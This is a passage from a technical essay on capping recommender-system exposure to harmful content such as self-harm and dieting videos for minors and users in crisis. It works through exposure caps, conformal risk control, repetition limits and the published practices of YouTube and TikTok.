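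Sometimes no ranking can meet the cap. If B were the only harmless candidate, harmful items would have to fill the other two positions, giving them an exposure of at least 1.131. The solver would then report that the linear programme has no solution, whereas a penalty always returns a list. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from outside the groups in question when a fairness rule is impossible to meet. Here, a platform could similarly fetch more harmless candidates, or show a shorter list if it can't find any.

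The result also depends on the exposure curve. On an app that shows one full-screen video at a time, the three positions might have exposures of 1, 0.95 and 0.9. Moving A from first to third place would then barely reduce its exposure, and to keep the average at 0.25, the platform could include A in only 28% of lists. Position also may not be the main influence on attention. Heuss and colleagues cite evidence that visually striking items attract more attention than their position predicts. If harmful videos tend to have striking images, a cap based on position alone will allow them more attention than intended.

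### The price of the cap

An engineer can reach nearly the same result by sorting. Instead of forbidding harmful exposure above B, the ranking pays a price λ (lambda) for each unit of it and maximises

utility − λ × (harmful exposure − B)

The term λ × B is the same for every ranking, so it doesn't affect the choice. What remains is a contribution of (uᵢ − λ × hᵢ) × vⱼ from each item, and the best order sorts items by

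relevance − λ × harm

If an item with a lower adjusted score is above one with a higher adjusted score, swapping them raises the list's total exposure-weighted score by the difference in their scores multiplied by the difference in their exposure. No unsorted list can therefore be better than the sorted one. Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022) prove this in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* for any exposure weights that decrease down the list and apply equally to every item.

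λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which economists call a shadow price. In the example, the penalty applies only to A, so A's score is 0.9 − λ. As λ increases, A drops one place each time its score falls below another item's.

| Price λ | Order | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | B, A, C | 0.631 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | B, C, A | 0.5 |
| Above 0.4 | B, C, D | 0 |

Harmful exposure never rises as λ rises, so software can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At each step it tries the middle value, then raises λ if exposure is above the cap and lowers it if exposure is below.

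The price also measures how much utility would be lost by tightening the cap. At a cap of 0.25 the price is 0.4, so tightening the cap by 0.01 would lower utility by 0.004. At this price A ties with D, and sorting can produce either BCA, which exceeds the cap, or BCD, which has no harmful exposure. Tkachenko and colleagues break such ties by raising the price very slightly. In the example this always selects BCD, which keeps the platform within the cap but lowers utility by 16%, whereas a mixture would lower it by 10%.

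The adjusted score resembles RankAid's penalty, but here the cap determines the size of the penalty, which grows with the harmful item's lead. Suppose a platform has a fixed penalty of 0.35, which puts A in third place. The user then has a bad week, and the scores of B, C and D fall to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With the same penalty, A scores 0.55 and moves up to second, with an exposure of 0.631. An exposure cap of 0.5 would raise the penalty to just over 0.5 and keep A in third place.

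### Limits that link many users

When a cap applies to each user's exposure, the platform can calculate each list separately. A limit that covers many users at once can make one user's list depend on what others have seen. For example, if a platform allows only 1,000 minors to see a new video until a moderator has reviewed it, whether the video can appear in one teenager's list depends on how many other minors have already seen it.

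Fairness research often deals with this kind of problem, because a creator's exposure adds up across all users' lists. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a problem the system has to solve for all users together.

However, a limit shared between users can be very harmful when the goal is safety. Suppose the user in a bad week and the ordinary user from the four-item example share an average cap of 0.25.

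| | Ordinary user | User in a bad week |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Harmful exposure with separate caps | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmful exposure with a shared cap | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shared cap, the user in a bad week receives all the harmful exposure. Replacing D with A in third place gains 0.6 of relevance for this user and only 0.4 for the other, so the optimiser uses the whole allowance where it adds the most engagement. Total utility is about 2% higher than with separate caps, and a dashboard with only the average would show that the platform had met its limit. The same would happen with the new video, since the 1,000 minors allowed to see it would be the ones most likely to watch it.

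Meeting a constraint only on average across users is much less of a problem in fairness research than in safety. A musician who gets few listeners in one city and many in another has still reached an audience, but a teenager who sees many videos about despair isn't helped when other teenagers see fewer. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that an earlier method by Shah, Soni and Chevalier, which used one average shadow price for all users, met its constraints only on average, which would be a serious flaw in a safety system.

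Equalising harmful exposure would not help either. Do and colleagues warn that a system can reduce inequality by making some people worse off without benefiting anyone. A platform aiming for equal exposure could achieve it by showing more dieting videos to teenagers who currently see few. The sensible rule is a maximum level of harmful exposure for each vulnerable user, with any shared limit applied in addition.

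Some fairness goals contradict a safety cap. *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) includes the goal of showing each item evenly to different groups of users, such as age categories. This could prevent discrimination in job advertisements, but for a dieting video it would push the platform to show the video to 14-year-olds as much as to adults.

### Calculating the ranking in time

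Tkachenko and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds for ranking a feed, since a page should respond within 100 milliseconds and the network needs some of that time. With a single cap per user, this limit is easy to meet because twenty rounds of halving require sorting the candidates only twenty times.

Applying several caps at once requires several penalties, which take longer to find. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore calculate the penalties in advance for a sample of users and predict them for everyone else. For each new user, their system takes a weighted average of the penalties for the ten most similar people in the sample, uses it to adjust the relevance scores, and sorts the items by the adjusted scores.

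They tested this on film ratings, with 750 users in the sample and 250 others held back. Predicted prices met the constraints nearly as often as exact ones and kept within the time limit, even with 1,000 films and five constraints. A single average price for all users did worse. The constraints on films were mostly minimum shares for themes such as race and freedom of speech. A second test, on news, included upper limits, such as 10% of exposure for sport in a list of 50. These limits are very similar in form to a harm cap, but the researchers tested them on only six people.

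Predicting the penalty on harmful exposure from an average over similar users is a safety risk, because the average will tend to be too low for the person with the most extreme feed, whose harmful items outscore other items by the most. Adding up the harmful exposure in a finished list takes almost no time, so a platform can check every list and raise the penalty whenever the total exceeds the cap.

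LinkedIn has built software that handles limits linking users on a far larger scale. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it matches users with items under budgets, delivery limits and frequency limits. The software gives each item a penalty, works out every user's best choices given those penalties, and raises the penalty on any item that exceeds its limit. Once the penalties are fixed, users' choices don't depend on each other, so many processors can share the work. The new version is at least ten times faster than its predecessor.

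Small changes in the data can change the solution of a linear programme sharply. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues, 2026) limits this by adding a term that discourages extreme assignments, which bounds how much the result can change between runs. LinkedIn typically runs its programmes on a schedule, such as daily or weekly, which is fast enough to limit exposure to an unreviewed video but too slow to protect someone whose crisis began a few hours ago.

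Do and colleagues replace the linear programme with the Frank–Wolfe method. For each user, it calculates how much the overall objective would improve if each item got slightly more exposure, sorts the items by that improvement, and blends the new ranking into the existing mixture. It repeats these steps until the mixture stops changing much. Their version has to process all users together, but Usunier and colleagues adapted it to handle one request at a time, with about as much computation as ordinary sorting.

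Their method needs a smooth goal, and a hard cap is not smooth. An engineer could instead use a penalty that grows as the user's average harmful exposure rises above the limit, but the average would then settle above that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and A's score falls by four times the excess. A keeps appearing until its score has fallen by 0.4, where it ties with D, so the average settles at 0.35. With a multiplier of 40, it would settle at 0.26. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes four times as many, and someone in crisis may make only a few before the danger has passed.

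*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) replaces linear programmes with a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a table of positive numbers until each row and column sums to one. No entry reaches zero, so every item keeps some chance of appearing in every position. That is harmless in a dating app, but a safety system would have to remove forbidden items beforehand.

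### Few applications to harmful content

No study published by December 2026 appears to have tested this linear programme with a harm cap on content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The closest recent work uses other methods. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues use a penalty without a cap. *SafeCRS* (Hao and Xu, 2026) trains a conversational recommender to respect sensitivities that users reveal, including a history of self-harm. This reduced safety violations on its benchmark by up to 96.5% compared with the system that gave the best recommendations, but the training does not cap exposure. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) sets a statistical bound on unwanted recommendations.

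On misinformation, *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) is closer to the fairness methods. Its method reorders a feed to give credible posts more exposure while staying close to the platform's own order. In its model, users have a fixed chance of stopping after each post, so exposure falls by a constant proportion at each position. A weight sets the balance between promoting credible posts and keeping the platform's order, so here too the resulting exposure has no fixed limit.

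*Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023), an earlier study, did optimise harmful exposure directly. It treated videos as points in a network and recommendations as links between them. Its algorithm repeatedly replaces the link whose removal most reduces harmful exposure. On YouTube data with several hundred thousand links, 100 replacements halved total harmful exposure, and the new recommendations were at most 5% less relevant. So few changes can have a large effect because some links lead to much more harmful material than others. However, the total is a poor guide to any one viewer's exposure, and a person who seeks out harmful videos may never come across the replaced links.

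The mathematics works in live products. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial recommender that uses Lagrange multipliers to divide limited exposure between novel items and those likely to sell. In theory some items receive a fraction of the exposure, but the production system rounds each fraction to all or nothing to save time. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle to using such methods for safety. Suitable data has been scarce, and *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) was released partly so that researchers could test methods that balance engagement against unwanted exposure to sensitive content.

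Two theoretical results suggest what such tests should look for. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful items but lets users find them on their own. If users' tastes never change, adding harm to the platform's objective does not change the best recommendations, however heavily harm is weighted, because the platform can reduce harm only by drawing users towards its safe recommendations, which is the same as maximising clicks. A cap measured only on recommendations would therefore miss the harmful videos a teenager searches for because the feed no longer shows them. The four-item example still holds, since there the platform itself recommends A.

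*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a problem with penalties that rise after a sign of harm and then fade. The system can repeat the same harmful sequence when similar circumstances return. A penalty calculated from a permanent cap avoids this, because the cap still applies after exposure falls.

### When a single list exceeds the cap

In the four-item example, half the lists give A an exposure of 0.5, which is twice the cap. Singh and Joachims guarantee their constraints only in expectation, meaning on average over many draws. That may be good enough for a job applicant, because many employers see the lists, but a user in crisis may open the app once that night and get BCA, which exceeds the cap.

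Singh and Joachims also suggest basing the random draw on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same order. This is reasonable for fairness between applicants, but it would be a serious mistake in a safety system because half the users would get BCA every time and always be over the cap.

Fresh draws for each session are better but still uneven. Over ten sessions, a user has a 17% chance of getting BCA at least seven times. Alternating the two lists removes this risk, because any two consecutive sessions then average exactly 0.25.

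When several harmful items compete for positions, the way software splits the table into rankings also matters. Suppose B is always first, harmful item X is second in half the lists, and harmful item Y is third in half the lists, with C and D filling those positions otherwise. One split puts X and Y together in half the lists and neither in the rest, so its worst list has a harmful exposure of 1.131. Another split puts exactly one of them in every list, so its worst list has a harmful exposure of 0.631. The average harmful exposure is the same in both splits. Heuss and colleagues choose among splits to avoid lists in which one item stands out too much, and a platform could do the same to avoid lists with several harmful items.

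A stricter approach requires every list to meet the limit. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) presents algorithms that sample only rankings with an allowed number of items from each group near the top. "Ex post" means that the rule holds for the list actually drawn. These algorithms limit the number of items instead of their exposure, which may suit a feed where people watch everything in the first few positions.

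A tail-risk limit is a compromise that restricts the average over the worst cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. In recommender research, *Equity by Design?* (2026) combines a tail-risk measure for consumers with a minimum exposure for producers. The effects of a limit of 0.25 differ considerably depending on what it applies to.

| What must not exceed 0.25 | Share of lists with A in third place | Loss of utility |
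|---|---|---|
| Average of all lists | 50% | 10% |
| Average of the worst half | 25% | 13% |
| Every list | 0% | 16% |

The same measure also applies to users. In the earlier example of the girl who saw 91 dieting videos, the average for all ten teenagers is 10, but the average for the worst-affected tenth is 91. On a platform with a million minors, though, the worst 1% is 10,000 people, and one extreme case can still go unnoticed in their average. Tail risk is more useful for monitoring a whole platform than for protecting an individual. For minors and people in crisis, a cap on every list is the safer choice, and in this example it lowers utility by only six percentage points more than the average cap does.

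### What creators lose

A cap takes exposure away from the people who make the capped videos. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, propose that a fair ranking should leave every item at least as well off as a random order would. In the four-item example, a random order gives each item an average exposure of 0.53. With the cap of 0.25, A gets less than half of that, so the cap breaks their rule. (So does ordinary ranking by relevance, which never shows D.)

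However, the rule applies to an item's total exposure across all users, which makes the conflict smaller. If ten people have identical scores and only one has a cap of 0.25, the other nine still see A first, so A's total exposure is 9.25, compared with 5.33 in a random order. The cap mainly hurts creators whose audience consists largely of protected users. Someone who makes recovery videos for teenagers with eating disorders could lose most of their viewers if the platform mislabels the videos, with no adult audience to make up for the loss.

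If a platform compensates such creators with a guaranteed minimum exposure, new users may get worse recommendations. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) explains how this can happen. A system has only weak estimates of a new user's preferences, so giving that user an unpopular item appears to do little harm. In the paper's model, new users can therefore receive the items that people like least overall, even when the system tries to protect the worst-served user. In a test on recommendations of scientific papers, the guarantee did not make matters worse for new users on average. But a guarantee for makers of harmful videos could send those videos to newly opened accounts, some of which belong to teenagers, so the caps on individual users should always override it.

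Sharing out the exposure that a cap still allows is safer and can have very little effect on utility. Suppose two equally harmful videos about sadness have relevance scores of 0.90 and 0.89, and the cap leaves room for one of them in third place. An ordinary optimiser always picks the first, so the second video's creator gets no exposure. Alternating the two lowers utility by only 0.0025 and leaves the viewer's harmful exposure unchanged. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) offers a general method for this kind of problem, which treats individual items fairly on average and keeps every list within the limits for each group.

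## Setting a limit with a statistical guarantee

Harmful videos that a classifier misses don't count towards an exposure cap, so a list can exceed its cap without the platform detecting it. Conformal risk control can correct for such errors. The platform tests harm-score thresholds on past users, for whom it knows which items were unwanted, and picks one that keeps the expected share of unwanted items below a chosen level. If the harm scores are inaccurate, this leads to a stricter threshold, which removes more harmless videos but still meets the limit.

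### The procedure

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method for any model whose caution depends on a single adjustable number. Applying it to a feed takes three steps.

1. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each user, such as the share of unwanted items in their list.
2. Hold back n calibration users, whose data plays no part in training the model. (A model looks better than it is on data it has learned from.)
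3. For each threshold, work out the average loss these users would have had, called the observed risk. Choose the least strict threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × observed risk + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 calibration users and a target of 5%, this becomes 0.999 × observed risk + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the observed risk can be at most 4.905%. A hypothetical platform that hides videos above a certain harm score might get these results:

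| Hide videos scored above | Observed risk | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.20% | 7.29% |
| 0.6 | 5.60% | 5.69% |
| 0.5 | 4.95% | 5.05% |
| 0.4 | 4.20% | 4.30% |

The platform has to use 0.4. At 0.5 the observed risk is below 5%, but not by enough.

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the next user's loss, which could be as high as 1. If the 999 known losses add up to 49 and the next user's list is entirely unwanted, the total is 50, which is 5% of 1,000. The proof assumes that each of the 1,000 users was equally likely to be the new one.

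This allowance matters more in small samples. With 99 calibration users the observed risk can be at most 4.04%, and with 19 it has to be zero. A target of zero is impossible with any number of users, because 1/(n + 1) is never zero. The method therefore suits material a platform wants to limit but is unsuitable for material it has to filter out completely.

The actual risk should also be close to the target, because the procedure picks the least strict threshold that passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected risk with 999 users is at least 4.8%, provided that the losses of different users don't jump at the same threshold. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that uses more of the permitted risk. Under a limit of 0.02, it made the lists more useful but raised the average loss from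 0.0111 to 0.0125. A safety team might prefer the lower loss to the more useful lists.

### Stricter has to mean safer

The guarantee requires that tightening the threshold never increases anyone's loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the risk can come close to 100% no matter what target is set.

The share of unwanted items doesn't always meet the condition. If one video in a list of 20 is unwanted, the share is 5%. A stricter threshold that removes ten harmless videos but misses the unwanted one raises the share to 10%. A platform can avoid this by always dividing the number of unwanted videos by 20, as long as it doesn't refill the empty places.

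A more general repair replaces each user's loss at a threshold with their highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) confirms that this restores the guarantee. The resulting threshold may be stricter than necessary.

### Removing and replacing videos on Kuaishou

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (RecSys 2025), De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video platform. They began with a month of viewing by 7,601 people, each of whom had reported at least one video or pressed "do not recommend" on it. The average user watched 7,417 videos that month.

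Even these users rarely flagged anything. Sixty percent of them flagged fewer than one video in 1,000, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. Kuaishou's ordinary feed would have met a 5% target with no filtering, so the researchers set targets as percentage reductions instead. Flagged and unflagged videos had much the same pattern of watch time, so a platform can't rely on engagement to identify what people object to.

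In the main experiment, the researchers built lists of up to 20 videos and compared two ways of handling videos below the threshold. One removed them, and the other replaced them with videos the same user had already watched and not flagged. Both achieved at least the requested reduction, and removal often exceeded it.

Removal sharply lowered NDCG, the measure of ranking accuracy, as the requested reduction grew, because fewer videos remained. Replacement kept NDCG higher. Recall, the share of relevant videos that appear in the list, fell with both methods, since a video the user has already seen takes the place of a new one they might have liked. At a requested reduction of 100%, the system had to remove or replace the entire list, and even replacement could leave it short when suitable videos the user had already seen ran out.

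Lists shrink so much partly because De Toni and colleagues filtered by how well each video matched the user's tastes, which removed the least appealing videos first. In their illustration, an unwanted item scores 5 and three acceptable items score 1. Removing the unwanted item requires a threshold above 5, which also removes the other three. Someone drawn into videos about despair is in the same position, because the most harmful candidates have the highest scores. The method also works with other scores, so a platform should apply the threshold to harm scores or predicted complaints.

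Choosing replacements is a bigger problem for people in crisis. At first the method missed its targets because users flagged a few replacement videos only on the second viewing. Limiting replacements to videos the user had watched at least part of the first time solved this. Requiring that they had watched half or all of the video left fewer replacements and shorter lists. But a person in crisis may have watched a video about despair to the end without flagging it, and this rule would treat that video as a safe replacement. Videos that reviewers have cleared would be a better source.

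De Toni and colleagues also found that the threshold depended heavily on people who flag a lot. Users who flagged fewer than one video in 1,000 could get a larger reduction than requested, because other people's flags had made the threshold stricter for everyone. The researchers suggest giving each user a personal threshold where there is enough data. That makes sense if people who flag little are content, but if they are silent because they are in distress, a personal threshold would remove the protection they get from other people's flags.

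All these results come from past data on one platform, and no user saw the altered lists.

### What an average can hide

A platform can meet a 5% target for harmful videos even if 5% of its users see nothing else. For example, if it shows 1,000 users a list of 20 videos each, 50 users could see only harmful videos as long as the other 950 see none.

| | No harmful videos | One harmful video | 20 harmful videos | Average share |
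|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 0 users | 1,000 users | 0 users | 5% |
| Platform B | 950 users | 0 users | 50 users | 5% |

Real exposure is uneven too. In a British survey by the research agency Revealing Reality (2025), 37% of children had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. Of those who had seen content encouraging suicide, 27% had seen it ten or more times on at least one platform. Girls, children with low wellbeing and children with special educational needs were more likely to see high-risk content. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, ran a follow-up in April and May 2026 and found little change since Britain's children's codes took effect. Around half of girls had still seen high-risk content in the past week.

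The platform can make the guarantee apply more directly to individuals by giving a user a loss of 1 if their list contains more than one harmful video, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same procedure then limits the share of users with such lists. With 999 calibration users and a target of 1%, at most nine of them may have more than one harmful video in their list. Platform B would far exceed this limit.

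The guarantee also averages over the samples of calibration users a platform might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images with a target risk of 10%, using 1,000 random divisions of the data. The risk averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the repetitions. A platform calibrates on only one sample, so its risk could also exceed the target.

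Adding a safety margin to the observed risk allows for the possibility that the sample understates the true risk by chance. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of users and δ is the accepted chance of missing the target. If the target is a risk of at most 5% and δ is also 5%, the margin with 999 users is 3.9 percentage points, so the observed risk can be at most 1.1%. With 100,000 users, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points and the limit rises to 4.6%. Large platforms have this much data for their users as a whole, but not for every small group.

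### Calibrating separately for minors

Suppose minors make up a tenth of users and 20% of what they see is harmful, compared with 3% for adults. The average across all users is 4.7%, which passes a 5% target with 999 calibration users. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a method can work for the majority and fail a minority completely without the overall figure showing it.

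The remedy is to run the procedure on minors alone, which gives them their own threshold. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the guarantee then holds for each group. If a group has fewer than 1/target − 1 calibration users, the procedure uses its strictest setting.

| Target for the group | Fewest calibration users | Highest observed risk with 999 users |
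|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.905% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.901% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0% |

A large platform can easily find 999 minors and could set separate thresholds for younger and older teenagers. But the guarantee covers only users the platform has identified as minors, so a 15-year-old registered as an adult gets the adult threshold.

Smaller groups overlap, so four yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a girl or having low wellbeing, produce 16 combinations, and some will contain very few people. Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each broad group as a whole, rather than each combination, and then combine the results. In a feed, this would mean applying the strictest threshold of any group the user belongs to. The guarantee still holds for every group, but some users lose more harmless videos than necessary.

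People in crisis are much harder to calibrate for. If 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, a platform would have to sample about 99,000 users to find the 99 it needs for a 1% target, and it would have to know which ones they were. Using a detector's flags doesn't solve this, because only 1.6% of flagged users in the earlier example were in crisis. A guarantee for flagged users would again be an average over mostly people who aren't in crisis. Volunteers who consent to share their feeds and health histories could supply the data, but they may differ from people who would never volunteer.

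### When future users differ from past ones

The guarantee can fail if users change after calibration. Some changes are easy to correct by reweighting the calibration data. For example, if minors are 10% of the calibration users but 20% of the audience during school holidays, the platform can count each minor twice and each adult 0.89 times. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that reweighting works only if the platform can quantify the change.

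No such weight is available for someone whose crisis began last night. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for unknown changes, but it adds up the differences between the new user and every calibration user. With 999 calibration users, a difference of 0.1% each adds 99.9 percentage points to the 5% target, which leaves no useful guarantee.

Rabbit holes are a harder case because the threshold changes the data. A looser threshold may let users fall into rabbit holes that the calibration users, who had a stricter feed, never encountered.

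Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by starting at the safest setting and loosening it in small steps, with new data each time. A step is allowed only if

observed risk + sampling margin + τ × size of the step ≤ target

Here τ (tau) is an upper estimate of how much the risk could rise per unit of loosening because people's behaviour changes. Suppose strictness runs from 1, where users see only videos that reviewers have cleared, down to 0. The target is 5%, the sampling margin is 1 percentage point, and τ is 10 points. Moving from 1 to 0.8 requires an allowance of 2 points for changed behaviour, so the observed risk at 0.8 can be up to 2%. Moving straight to 0.6 would require 4 points, so the observed risk there would have to be zero. If the platform stops at 0.8 and collects new data there, the next step to 0.6 again requires only 2 points.

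The platform has to guess τ from what it knows about its users, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. Rabbit holes also take time to form, so each step should last long enough for one to show up in the data. Li and colleagues tested their method on predictions of loan defaults, where people react to a lender's rules. Reactions to changes in a feed may be faster and less predictable.

Loosening a filter also requires an estimate of the risk at the looser setting. User reports can't provide it, since nobody can report a video that the filter has hidden.

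### When people don't report

If the loss counts only reported videos, the guarantee covers only those. If users report one in ten of the harmful videos they see, a list that is half harmful has a measured loss of 5% and meets the target. Someone in crisis who reports nothing has a loss of zero however bad their feed is, and adding more such people to the calibration sample loosens the threshold.

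In a survey by the regulator Ofcom in late 2025, only 15% of children had told an adult about harmful content they had seen, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’* (2026). Better reporting tools can help, but a teenager still has to decide to start a report. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told a US Senate committee that 82% of teenagers completed a redesigned reporting process, even though it had more steps. He attributed this to the steps being useful at a difficult moment (Bejar, 2023).

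Instead of relying on reports, a platform can pay reviewers to label the videos that the calibration users would see. For 999 users with lists of 20, that is at most 19,980 videos per threshold, about as many as in the *MetaHarm* collection. Lists at different thresholds will share many of these videos. Reviewers can also label videos that the current filter hides, so the platform can test a looser setting before applying it to any user.

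But reviewers miss harm that depends on the viewer. Béjar testified that in half of the experiences teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. The safest loss therefore counts a video as unwanted if either a reviewer or the user objects to it, even if the other does not.

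## Limiting repeated exposure over time

For content that does harm only in quantity, the constraint has to cover a sequence of lists, so the platform must keep some record of what each user has already seen. A video about dieting, for example, can pass every check on a single list because a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it, the user doesn't object, and its harm score is well under the exposure cap. But a teenager who opens the app eight times a day may get such a video every time.

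### Gaps, quotas and fading counts

The simplest rule is a minimum gap between similar items. A platform might require at least four other videos between any two about dieting. This breaks up runs and requires a record of only the last few videos. However, it limits only the share of the feed that is about dieting, so someone who watches 200 videos in an evening could still see 40 dieting videos.

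A quota limits how many videos on a topic a user can see in a given period. With a quota of five a day, a user sees at most five dieting videos, whether they watch 20 videos in total or 200. But if the quota restarts at midnight, they can see five just before and five just after. A quota per session is weaker still, because closing and reopening the app may start a new session. A rolling quota, such as five in any 24 hours, avoids both problems, but the platform has to store the time of each view.

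A quota also has a hard edge. The fifth dieting video ranks as if the user had seen none, and the sixth can't appear at all. A fading count tightens the limit gradually. Each sad video adds 1 to a running count, the count shrinks as the user watches other things, and the ranking subtracts a multiple of it from the relevance of any further sad video:

new score = relevance − α × count

After each video, the platform multiplies the count by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 if the video was sad. It could add the video's harm score instead of 1. Suppose α is 0.2, γ is 0.8, every sad video has a relevance of 0.85, and every other video has a relevance of 0.60.

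| Position | Count | Score of a sad video | Video shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | Sad |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 | Sad |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.49 | Other |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.56 | Other |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.62 | Sad |
| 6 | 1.92 | 0.47 | Other |

Over a long session the feed settles at three sad videos in every ten. Without the count, every video would be sad.

If the user then has a bad week, the relevance of sad videos might rise to 0.95 and that of the others fall to 0.40. The same rule now shows four sad videos in a row, and every second video after that is sad. The count can never exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which is 5 here, so lowering α to 0.1 would limit the penalty to 0.5. That is less than the sad videos' lead of 0.55, so the whole feed would be sad. An engineer should therefore choose α and γ so that the maximum penalty exceeds any possible lead, and add a quota in case the share of sad videos is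 still too high.

The effect also depends on whether the count fades with each video or with time. In the example it fades with each video, so it limits the share of sad videos, as a gap does, and 200 videos in an ordinary week would include about 60 sad ones. If the count instead halved every 24 hours, two sad videos in quick succession would raise it to about 2. It would take 16 hours to fall to 1.25, the level below which a sad video again outscores the others, so someone who scrolled all evening would see two sad videos.

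### What YouTube and TikTok say they do

YouTube announced limits on repeated recommendations for teenagers on 2 November 2023, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube adjusts recs to protect teens from “repeated messages about idealized standards”* (2023). The company had asked its advisory committee of outside experts which videos are harmless when seen once but could trouble some young viewers when seen repeatedly. YouTube's guide, *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, lists three categories of such videos and explains that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after repeated messages about ideal standards. The Star's *YouTube to better protect teens from content idealising body types* (2024) reported in September 2024 that YouTube was applying the limits worldwide. A later version of the guide, *Building content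 recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, lists six categories.

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021) reported that the feed already avoided recommending two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. TikTok was also testing ways to avoid recommending a series of videos on certain themes. The post described a separate problem in which videos on topics such as loneliness or weight loss make up most of what someone watches, even if they never appear together.

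| Platform and date | Content whose repetition it limits |
|---|---|
| TikTok, December 2021 (tests) | Extreme dieting or fitness, sadness, breakups |
| YouTube, November 2023 | Comparing physical features and idealising some types; idealising particular fitness levels or body weights; social aggression, meaning non-contact fights and intimidation |
| YouTube, added later | Teenagers being cruel, or encouragement to ridicule others; delinquency or negative behaviour; unrealistic or bad financial advice |
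| TikTok, 2025 | Topics including borderline extreme dieting and fitness, nudity and sexual activity, and mental-health narratives |

None of YouTube's six categories covers sadness or depression, although the European Commission's guidelines list content that glorifies or trivialises depression as a risk when shown repeatedly.

TikTok calls its method dispersion. Grover and Wang, who led safety and content products at the company, explain it in a later post. The system checks a set of videos eligible for recommendation for repeated themes, such as sadness or extreme diets. If several videos share such a theme, it replaces some with videos about other topics. TikTok applies this to recovery and educational videos too. Grover and Wang say experts have told them that banning such videos could leave people more isolated, so TikTok allows them but limits how often it recommends them.

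Their description covers one set of videos at a time and doesn't mention a count that carries over to the next. If each set contained ten videos and dispersion left one sad video in each, a user who watched 200 videos would still see 20 sad ones. A platform that wants to limit the total has to keep count across sets.

TikTok also now filters some material that it used to disperse. The Star's *TikTok attempts to rein in weight loss posts* (2024) reports that in May 2024 TikTok began keeping potentially dangerous weight-loss posts out of the main feed, partly to "interrupt repetitive content patterns". Software flags the posts, and moderators then decide whether to restrict them further or remove them.

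Neither company says in these documents how many similar videos a user may see, or over what period. Grover and Wang count more than 15 updates to the dispersion system in a year. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) write in *Measuring Risk* that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for the EU, which lists the topics in the last row of the table, gives few details about whether the company's measures work. The assessment reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered hashtags or keywords by March 2025, but Chapman and Steinberg object that nobody can tell from this number whether the filters succeed.

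A more useful figure would be the number of dieting videos that the most exposed 1% of teenagers saw in a week, before and after the change. TikTok could probably produce this figure, since it has compared users with and without its anti-repetition measures, according to a company document that The Next Web describes. The European Commission has preliminarily found TikTok's measures against addictive design inadequate.

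### When recommendations change what people like

Gaps, quotas and counts don't account for changes in the user's tastes. People often come to like more of what they watch, so today's recommendations can affect what they look for next month. Jerry Chee of Cornell University and colleagues, three of them at Meta, modeled this effect in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, presented at the KDD conference in 2024.

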